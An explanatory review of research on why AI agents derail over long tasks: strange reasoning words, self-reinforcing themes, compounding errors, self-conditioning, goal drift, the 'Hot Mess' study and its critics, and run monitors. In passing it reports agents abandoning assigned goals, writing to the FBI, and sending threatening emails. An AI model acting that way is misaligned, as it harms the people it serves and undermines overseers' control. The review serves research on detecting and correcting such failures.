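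A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* cites the study's finding that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. At that rate, a word that normally makes up one in every million words would make up one in 17. The odd words were more common when o3 answered hard science questions than in the tests for deception, so they don't seem to be mainly a way of hiding something from testers.

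GPT-5 has used some of the same words. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found many uses of "marinade" in GPT-5's reasoning, including a note that it "must ensure marinade", and couldn't work out what the word meant.

People disagree about whether "marinade" means anything. When a user asked GPT-5, its reply defined the word as shorthand for a requirement that has to be built into the solution. This fits METR's example, but the user had already told GPT-5 that it used the word often, so it may have invented a plausible meaning.

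Another user put several of o3's odd words into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them without comment. When the user substituted random words, o3 remarked on the nonsense and the words affected its output. This suggests that o3 treats its odd words as filler in prompts, although it might treat them differently in its own reasoning.

Cutting off the reasoning where the strange text begins makes the final answers less accurate. The drop could come from losing the strange text or from losing any ordinary reasoning that follows it, since the cut removes both. A fairer test would be to delete only the strange text and check whether accuracy still drops.

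It is also unclear how many models do this. A commenter on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* says that DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4 also have strange reasoning, and that only Anthropic's models seem free of it. A critic writes elsewhere that R1's reasoning is fluent when the model is set up properly, and that some hosting companies had misconfigured it, causing it to produce unrelated tokens. An evaluator who sees such text should try another host before attributing it to the model.

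### Why text settles into particular themes

One explanation is that training rewards a certain style. If so, themes should differ between developers and change when a developer trains a new model, as they do in these tests. Traces of the same style should also appear in ordinary replies, though no one seems to have measured this.

The attractor post also reports tests of OLMo versions from different stages of training, which the model's developer publishes. After training on example answers, copies of the model sent each other identical offers of help, and at one point all five conversations were repeating exactly. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, they produced coding tutorials and fantasy stories instead. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, early versions discussed physics and vampire squid, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations consisted of "zen" messages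 about listening and waiting.

Training clearly affected the theme, but the zen style was probably a side effect, because this last stage normally rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. With only five conversations per version, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

The post suggests that a long, unusual conversation may weaken the effects of the assistant's training and return the model to base-model behaviour. That may explain the repetition, but not why the model repeats offers to help, since nothing in particular would lead a base model to keep making them.

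A second explanation is feedback. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a bias too slight to notice in one reply can grow out of control when a model keeps building on its own output. Suppose that a theme has a 1% chance of dominating at the start, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that every turn multiplies the odds by 1.2:

*odds after n turns* = (1/99) × 1.2ⁿ

The chance is still only about 3.5% after seven turns, but rises to about 71% after 30. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a pattern that dominates longer conversations could be absent from those that end early, as happened when the copies of Opus 4 could leave.

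If feedback is the cause, outside input should slow the process and a shorter memory should weaken it. The lower repetition in conversations between different models fits the first prediction. One reader of the attractor post got a result that fits the second by feeding the output of SmolLM-135M, a tiny open model, back into it. With only the last 64 tokens as context, the text stayed varied across 100,000 tokens, but with the last 256 it had become almost totally predictable by step 15,000 and never recovered. Nobody seems to have checked this result, and a large model may behave differently. Feedback also can't explain why the original bias was towards consciousness or protocols.

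Models may also be imitating stories about machines. Their training data contains plenty of fiction in which computers become conscious, despair or break down, and a model with no task might continue such a story. If so, models from different companies should show similar themes, since developers train on much of the same writing, and the themes should fade when a model plays a human.

The evidence that these themes come from fiction is mixed. One model in the attractor post ended its conversations by announcing that its kernel was hibernating and the system had halted, which could come from a film. GPT-5.2's endless protocols are harder to trace to fiction. When models played humans, the subject changed, but they still escalated or kept saying farewell. One copy of Grok played a bored office worker, and its conversation moved to fantasy football and video games, then escalated into capital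 letters and emojis. Claude, in a similar role, said goodbye over and over and closed an imaginary laptop.

These explanations are compatible, since feedback could amplify a bias that came from either training rewards or fiction. Researchers with an open model could distinguish between those two sources by training the model twice from scratch, once with stories about AI and once without, and then giving both versions the same later training. If both versions produce the same themes, the stories are probably not the cause.

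## Why one bad step leads to more

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects one. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then:

*chance of success* = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, this is 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500.

Small improvements in *p* go a long way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to *s*:

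*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, or 693 steps if it gets 99.9% right.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which fits ordinary mistakes better than derailment. If errors were independent, an agent that had just emailed the FBI would be as likely as before to check its stock on the next step. The runs described earlier did not follow that pattern, so something must make errors cluster.

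### How quickly success falls

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured the decline with nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of the four tasks, the model received a series of operations and had to keep several account balances up to date, follow a variable through reassignments, or apply edits to a short string. The fourth task, ToolQA, was closer to an agent's work. The model had to follow a hidden chain of nodes and could find the next node only by calling a tool to inspect the current one.

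Mittal fitted three types of curve to the results for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The formula above fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, the success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply.

The agents did worst on ToolQA. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
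| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |

Mittal writes that every model fell from near-perfect success to near zero within sixteen steps. This is roughly true of six of them, but Llama-3.2-1B and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite were already failing at two steps, and Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded in a third of its attempts at sixteen. All the percentages are consistent with 15 attempts each, a small enough sample that the occasional rises in the table may be due to chance.

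The formula fits the larger models' ToolQA results poorly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps, so the formula predicts 76% at sixteen, but it managed only 13%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the formula predicts 45% at sixteen steps, but the model never succeeded. Later steps were evidently harder. Formatting errors may be one reason. In 21% of all runs, the model produced output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs.

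Mittal also uses an average per-step reliability of 0.61 to project success rates on other benchmarks, and gets 42% for eight-step tasks and 24% for hundred-step tasks. These figures don't follow from the formula, since 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and no constant reliability would produce both figures. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could produce them, but that average wouldn't describe any particular agent.

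### Why agents can still finish long jobs

Agents nevertheless complete software tasks that take people hours. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months.

The choice of models is part of the explanation. The three proprietary models in Mittal's study are small and cheap, and two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024. Sinha and colleagues tested stronger models on a simple task, adding up numbers looked up in a list. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one reply and be right at least 80% of the time. At the same accuracy threshold, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

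The two kinds of test also measure task length differently. Mittal counted steps that all had to be right, while METR uses the time a person would need and scores the result. An agent that writes a faulty function, sees a test fail and fixes the function can still pass a METR task.

An agent that can't fix its mistakes must get 99.86% of its actions right to succeed half the time on a task that takes 500 actions. The accuracy it needs is much lower if it can fix them.

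The rules of a task determine how much a mistake harms an agent's chance of success. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) found that agents often chose a good action at each step but still failed long tasks. In one of their games, the agent deletes items from a list and may only move from left to right, so it can't go back for an item it missed. In another, it walks across a grid, where a wrong turn may add only a few moves. Two agents with the same accuracy per step could therefore have very different success rates if they played different games.

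### What recovery is worth

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that an agent is always either working or derailed. At each step, a working agent derails with probability *a*, and a derailed agent recovers with probability *b*. Let *D* be the share of steps that the agent spends derailed in the long run. Derailments and recoveries must then balance:

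*a*(1 − *D*) = *bD*, so *D* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of derailing at each step while it is on track (*a* = 0.01) and a 5% chance of recovering at each step while it is derailed (*b* = 0.05). It works for an average of 100 steps before it derails, then stays derailed for an average of 20, so over a long run it spends about 17% of its steps derailed. If *b* is 0.5 instead, it stays derailed for an average of only two steps, and the share falls to about 2%. If *b* is zero, the agent never recovers, so every run that continues long enough derails permanently.

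Since *D* depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, doubling the recovery rate lowers *D* as much as halving the derailment rate. Short tests will make an agent look better than it is. An agent that starts out working, with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, has an 8% chance of being derailed at step 10 and a 16% chance at step 50.

The model includes the number of steps but not the damage they cause. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's files may resume its task one step later with the files still missing.

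It also treats *b* as constant, which is probably wrong. Once an agent has written twenty messages about its business collapsing, all twenty may be in its context when it writes the next one. If they make another such message more likely, recovery becomes less likely the longer the derailment lasts. Recoveries were rare in Vending-Bench, and Mittal reports that agents seldom recovered from an error.

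Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Early errors may make agents more likely to make new ones, but the drop could also come from early errors carrying forward. If an agent gets an account balance wrong early on, later balances will be wrong too, even if it does every later sum correctly.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids this problem. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Suppose the total was 20 and the next word was worth −5, so the right answer was 15. If the model had wrongly put the total at 30 on the previous turn, an answer of 25 would still count as a correct step.

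Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which would not happen if errors were independent.

To find out why, the team replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any drop since the first turn had to come from the history's length. Accuracy dropped further when the history contained more errors. The team calls this self-conditioning, where a model makes more mistakes once its own earlier mistakes are in its context.

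Even Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. With no errors in the history, they were almost perfect at turn 100.

This probably happens because language models are trained to continue text. If most of the sums so far are wrong, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. Sinha and colleagues point out that models use the same ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt, so it would be hard to remove the tendency to repeat errors without harming this kind of learning. The feedback that may produce attractors could be a broader form of the same effect.

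Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors, and their reasoning did not refer back to past answers. Their accuracy may have held up because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right, which weakens the tendency to continue whatever came before. Or it may have held up because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they worked out each turn afresh.

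Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. When the team removed that model's earlier reasoning from the history, the model stopped reasoning, presumably because every earlier turn now looked like an answer given without any. Telling models to check their answers helped only partly.

Whether thinking protects an agent is less certain. Scaffolds often keep the model's reasoning in its context while it is making tool calls, so mistakes in the reasoning can accumulate there too. Claude's "Done." loop and its struggle over the area of a triangle both happened while it was reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic settings, on three agent benchmarks covering household tasks, general questions and online shopping.

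A model that gets a sum wrong is still attempting the task, so such errors don't show that self-conditioning leads to derailment. To test that, someone would have to insert a few melodramatic or irrelevant messages into a run that was going well and see whether the agent went on to write more like them.

### Agents that lose their goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift. Each agent managed a portfolio at a fictional firm, and its system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. The stocks fell into two groups, so the agent could not pursue both low emissions and high profits.

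The drift score compares the agent's actions in the test with its actions in a baseline run. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score is 0.2.

In one test, the agents received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never told them to switch. For instance, a pension trustee might complain about poor returns. All four models drifted, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A more emphatic system prompt, which told the agent it had only one goal, greatly reduced the drift.

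In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit as a means to its real goal, then had to switch to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell some of the old ones, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens. The other agents were also more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

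To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, so the system prompt was as far back as before but the history contained no trading. Most of the drift disappeared. Repeated tokens can themselves derail a model, as "poem" did with ChatGPT, but the filler doesn't seem to have derailed these agents.

Next they kept the user's messages from the profit phase and replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these messages. An agent that copied the pattern would write more random strings, call no tools and get the highest possible drift score. That would be derailment rather than goal drift, so this experiment comes closest to directly testing whether off-task text in the history leads to more off-task text.

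The researchers conclude that agents drift mainly because they match patterns in their context, but call the evidence from the random-string test only suggestive. The models that drifted most in that test were generally those that had drifted most before, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

### Taking over another agent's mistakes

The four models in that study are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents were under pressure to abandon a profit goal, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted more than trivially in 30 steps.

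The researchers then let GPT-4o mini trade for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal, and had a newer model take over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift, though neither had drifted on its own. The Claude and Gemini models with thinking usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

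In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini's history included a long phase spent on a temporary goal. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others spent new money correctly and described the goal as if they had recovered, but they kept the stocks they had inherited.

A model can also follow its own history too closely. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with thinking on switched to the new one.

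How reliably a model put the system prompt above a user's wishes was only loosely related to how well it resisted drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the worst at recovering from an inherited history.

The 30-step handover used a single run by GPT-4o mini, so the newer models might have reacted differently to another run. Some of the drift may also have come from confusion about the instructions, since GPT-5-mini did much worse when the system prompt did not explicitly state that its budget included the stocks it already held.

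The effect was also weaker in a second setting, where the agent ordered an emergency room's queue. It was told to put insured patients first, but was pressured to put the sickest first. After taking over a run that had drifted under this pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. The task was simpler because the agent only had to sort a list. Models may also tend to favor certain patients regardless of instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

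Inherited drift matters most in systems where one model continues another's work. A company might use a cheap model for routine steps and switch to a stronger one when something goes wrong. The stronger model would then continue from a history that may already be full of the cheap model's mistakes.

### Is it the length or the content?

Long histories usually contain more mistakes than short ones, so it is easy to mistake the effect of those mistakes for an effect of length. The clean-history test by Sinha and colleagues is the best evidence for separating the two. Length alone reduced accuracy in smaller models, but the largest models lost almost no accuracy over 100 turns unless the history contained errors. The repeated token in the trading experiment also suggests that content matters more than length, as do the Vending-Bench agents that kept selling for weeks after their histories had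 filled up.

Menon and colleagues found that most models drifted more after 32 steps on a temporary goal than after 16, which seems to support the idea that length increases drift. However, the longer phase also contained twice as many examples of the agent pursuing that goal.

Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways. In the normal version, the operations arrived one per turn and the model saw the full history. In the compressed version, they also arrived one per turn, but the model saw only recent messages and a record of the current state. In the single-prompt version, they all arrived at once. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% in the normal version, 50% in the compressed version and 33% in the single-prompt version.

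Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that the length of the context does not. The results suggest that cutting an agent's history can make it perform worse. But cutting the history also removes information the agent may need, so the results don't show that a long context is harmless.

By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped models that did not think before answering. Both findings could hold if removing old errors helps but removing facts or useful intermediate work does harm.

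Ideally, an agent would discard the errors in its history and keep the facts. Rakhsha and colleagues could do this in their games because their software had access to the true state and could replace the history with an accurate summary. Even then, the benefit varied by game and model, whereas telling the agent what to do next helped consistently. Most real agents have no such software and have to rely on summaries they write themselves.

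For large models, errors in the history seem to matter more than its length, at least at the lengths tested so far. Length may matter more in a long agent run, because a hundred web pages take up far more space than a hundred short sums.

### The "Hot Mess" study

If early errors shape what follows, one chance mistake could make two runs of the same task end very differently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, measured how much a model's failures vary from one attempt to the next. They wanted to know whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving like a "hot mess", with no consistent goal.

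Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

*error* = *bias*² + *variance*

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
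| 12, 12, 16, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. It describes the kind of error a model makes but not its size.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula designed for probabilities. For the software bugs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

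Error-incoherence increased with the length of the reasoning in every task where it could be measured, and with the number of actions in the software tasks. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so a further comparison looked at attempts at the same question. The longer half of those attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

Setting a larger reasoning budget made most models' errors slightly more consistent, perhaps because the models had more room to notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several attempts helped more, and cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging is useful for exam questions but less so for agents, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

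The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they became slightly less consistent or stayed about the same. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger versions made less error overall, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

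The team suggests that long runs are more incoherent because random deviations accumulate unless something corrects them, and because an agent often can't undo what it has done. They did not test this explanation.

### Objections to the study

The study drew several critical posts on the forum LessWrong. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English it suggests confused behaviour, but the measure can give a high incoherence score to a model that is nearly always right. In the example above, answers of 9, 11, 9 and 11 would score 100%, the same as 6, 14, 6 and 14. The measure would also count a model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same wrong answer.

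RobertM also argues that the team stressed the results in which larger models were less coherent, though in most experiments larger models were equally or more coherent. And the small models trained to imitate an optimiser were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about whether a very capable system would pursue a bad goal.

Two people who worked on the study replied in the comments on RobertM's post. One conceded that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The other apologised for a hasty blog post but defended the paper, arguing that the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors is very robust and that greater intelligence does not reliably remove the inconsistency. The team now uses the term "error-incoherence" and, in its revised summary, describes the relationship with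 intelligence as inconsistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* points out that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer one could make a case for any of them. The finding that longer reasoning produces more varied answers would then be explained by the nature of the question, whichever model answers it. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The objection affects the explanation more than the practical lesson, because someone who relies on a model for long tasks will still see more varied failures.

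The study's most important limitation for derailment, which the first reply acknowledges, is that it compares errors across separate attempts and does not measure whether errors within one attempt resemble each other. If an agent repeats the same apology 400 times in one run, but its other runs go well or fail in other ways, its errors may still count as incoherent.

Self-conditioning could make errors similar within a run but different between runs. A chance mistake early in a run would make similar mistakes more likely later, so runs with different early mistakes would behave more and more differently. This would fit Vending-Bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a good profit in one run and wrote to the FBI in another. No one seems to have tested this explanation by measuring consistency both within and between runs in the same set of runs.

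The team illustrates a hot mess with an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. That would be a derailment, but in their experiments they counted wrong answers and failed software tests, and did not measure how often a model abandoned its task.

*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test for why an agent failed. The agent might have lost track of something it read earlier, never looked for information it needed, or understood the situation and chosen badly. Researchers could replay failed runs with the relevant information repeated just before the bad decision. In the runs that still failed, they could give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information. The post predicts that the reminder would prevent most of the failures, but nobody appears to have run the test.

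## Detecting a derailed run and recovering it

An agent that has derailed rarely reports it, so its scaffold or a person has to detect it. A pass-or-fail score at the end comes too late to save the run and gives little information about what happened, since a run can score zero because of one wrong edit or hundreds of messages of despair. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found that such scores become less informative as tasks get longer.

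Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tried to detect meltdowns automatically as part of *Beyond pass@1*, a large study of how reliably agents complete longer tasks.

### Reliability on longer tasks

The study uses 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Khanal and his co-authors sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to 2 hours (long) and more than 2 hours (very long). Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

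The first of the study's four metrics is pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, plotted against task length. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent:

*pass^k* = *p*ᵏ

The average over many tasks can be much higher than this formula suggests. On τ-bench, an earlier test with retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight only about 2% of the time. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time.

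Khanal and colleagues define their reliability curve by pass^k, the chance of solving a task k times in a row, but their tables give only single-attempt success rates. DeepSeek V3 solved 79.8% of very long tasks. Its chance of solving a task three times in a row could be anywhere from 51%, if all the tasks were equally hard for it, to 80%, if it always solved the same ones.

A second metric gives partial credit for completed subtasks, weighted by importance. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, so the time a person takes is a poor guide to how long an agent's run will be.

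The third metric divides the variance in success among longer tasks by the variance among shorter ones. The four strongest models scored above 2.3 and the rest below 1.3, and Khanal and colleagues call a high score a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), so the success rates nearly determine the score. GLM-4.5 Air passed 90.7% of shorter tasks and 72.7% of longer ones:

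(0.727 × 0.273) / (0.907 × 0.093) = 2.35

The reported score is 2.37, and the same sum roughly reproduces the other nine scores. The metric therefore adds little information beyond the success rates, and it doesn't measure whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome.

The paper also argues that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, which would suggest that errors cluster, but self-conditioning is better evidence of clustering. The paper treats a long task as four short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have solved 33% of long ones, but it solved only 22%. However, eight of the ten models solved more long tasks than the same calculation predicts.

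### A meltdown detector based on entropy

The fourth metric is meant to find the step at which a meltdown begins. It looks at the last five tool calls, works out the share *p* of calls that went to each tool, and computes the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy measures how varied the calls are. For five calls to five different tools, to two tools, and to one tool, it comes to:

- five tools used once each: −5 × (0.2 × ln 0.2) = 1.61
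- one tool used three times and another twice: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67
- one tool used five times: −(1 × ln 1) = 0

The detector flags a run the first time *H* is above a threshold and has risen by more than a set amount over the previous five steps. The published threshold is 1.711 bits, so the logarithm has base 2 (with natural logarithms, *H* could never exceed 1.61). The set amount for the rise is 0.000, so any increase counts.

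Five calls can be divided among tools in only seven ways, so one can list everything the threshold does.

| Calls to each tool | *H*, natural log | *H*, bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.32 | Yes |

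In practice, the detector flags an agent that uses at least four different tools in five calls and whose calls were less varied five steps earlier.

The detector misses an agent that runs one command forever, because its entropy is zero. It also misses the paper's own example of disorganised behaviour, in which the agent reads, writes, reads, searches, reads and writes, because the sequence involves only three tools. But it would report a meltdown if a coding agent that had been reading files for a while did the sensible work of listing a folder, running a test, searching the web for the error message, opening a result and writing a fix.

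Khanal and colleagues set their detector's thresholds by automatic calibration on 1,590 runs of short tasks. They also describe a plan to label 50 runs by hand and choose the thresholds that best match the labels, but they leave the labelling to future work, and the table meant to show the detector's accuracy is blank. The published meltdown rates therefore measure how often the detector raised an alarm, and no one has shown how many of those alarms were meltdowns.

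### Do stronger models melt down more?

Two of the best models in the study had the highest alarm rates. The table shows results with the ordinary scaffold. The last column shows how the average partial-credit score on long and very long tasks changed when the agent also had a notepad.

| Model | Short tasks solved | Very long tasks solved | Very long runs flagged | Change with notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
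| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% | 13% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% | 19% | −0.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% | 4% | −0.14 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% | 0% | −0.03 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 55.6% | 0% | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0% | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.5% | 0% | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% | 0% | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.1% | 0% | −0.06 |
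| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 8.1% | 0% | −0.02 |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that strong models melt down more because they try ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead them to call one tool repeatedly with small changes. But calls to a single tool lower the entropy, so this behaviour would not trigger the detector.

One simpler explanation is that a model that uses many tools will set off the alarm more often, whether or not it is in trouble. Another is that longer runs give the detector more chances to flag them. The detector compares two windows of five calls, so it probably can't flag a run before about the tenth call, and every median onset in the paper is at step 10 or later. The scaffold also ended a run if the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times in six steps, or if it kept answering without a tool call after three reminders. As a result, some of the most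 obviously stuck agents may never have reached the point where the detector could flag them.

The pattern itself is inconsistent across models. Kimi K2.5 solved as many very long tasks as DeepSeek V3 but had about a fifth as many alarms, and GLM-4.5 Air had none. The claim would be more convincing if flagged runs failed more often than unflagged runs of the same length, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

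Next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, has a similar problem. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured it while a model worked on reasoning problems. With two scaffolds, long wrong attempts had low entropy, but with a third, wrong attempts had higher entropy than right ones. A threshold tuned on one scaffold may therefore flag right attempts instead of wrong ones on another.

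### Other warning signs

The simplest alternative is to look for exact repeats. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder when the agent has made five identical calls in a row. Changing even one character in the arguments resets the count, so the scaffold doesn't interrupt an agent that is reading a long file page by page, but it also misses one that keeps trying small variations of a failing command.

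*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) reduces each action to a simplified form before comparing it with earlier ones, and looks for two actions that alternate. It records whether each step adds anything new, such as a source or evidence, and treats a series of steps that add little as a sign of stagnation.

A monitor can also check whether the agent's actions change anything. *AutoSOTA* (2026), a system that automates research experiments, looks for repeated edits that never succeed and repeated attempts to install the same broken package. This check works less well when the agent should wait. In SentinelBench, for example, an agent may correctly watch an unchanged web page until the end.

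Software could also compare each message with the task description and flag text on another subject. This should find poems and screenplays, but it could miss the many derailed agents that keep writing about their task. The cases below come mostly from Vending-Bench. These detectors have apparently not been run on its logs, so the table relies on descriptions of the runs.

| Warning sign | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
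|---|---|---|
| Four or more tools in five calls | An agent trying tools at random | A loop with one tool |
| Five identical calls | An agent rerunning one failing command | A loop with small changes |
| No tool calls | o3-mini's last 1,300 or so messages | Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats, which it sent with its email tool |
| No change in the environment | Repeated failed installations | Haiku's threats, since each one added a sent email |
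| Text unrelated to the task | Gemini 2.0 Flash's story about the void | Haiku's threats, which concerned a real order |

The main argument for having a language model read the run is that a person who read two of Haiku's emails would see the problem at once. But a model judge costs money to run, and *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that it makes mistakes and may give different verdicts on the same run. The paper therefore uses fixed rules to detect trouble and a model only to give advice.

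In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a rule flags a possible loop, and a model then decides whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. The model receives counts of errors and repeated failures along with the last 24 actions, and is instructed to lean towards letting the agent continue. It doesn't receive the task, so it could recognise a loop but not an agent that is working on the wrong task.

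A judge's instructions can also exclude most kinds of derailment. The judge in *Agent MechSuits* (2026) looks for "output collapse", which covers only near-verbatim repetition and text that breaks off mid-sentence. Its instructions exclude incoherence, so it would have to pass a complete message claiming to come from the fundamental laws of reality if the message appeared only once.

### What transcripts reveal

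The UK AI Security Institute combined several of these methods to study 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times. Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts, then used software to check whether the patterns they noticed were common.

Some models stopped trying and wrote long messages of resignation. One addressed its reader as "My dearest friend" before explaining that the obstacle was insurmountable. Three models typically wrote messages of nearly 1,000 characters, while the others wrote 100 or fewer. These three models' messages tended to get longer as an attempt went on, and the long messages appeared where tool calls became rare. Long messages combined with few tool calls could therefore be an early warning, at least for models that fail this way.

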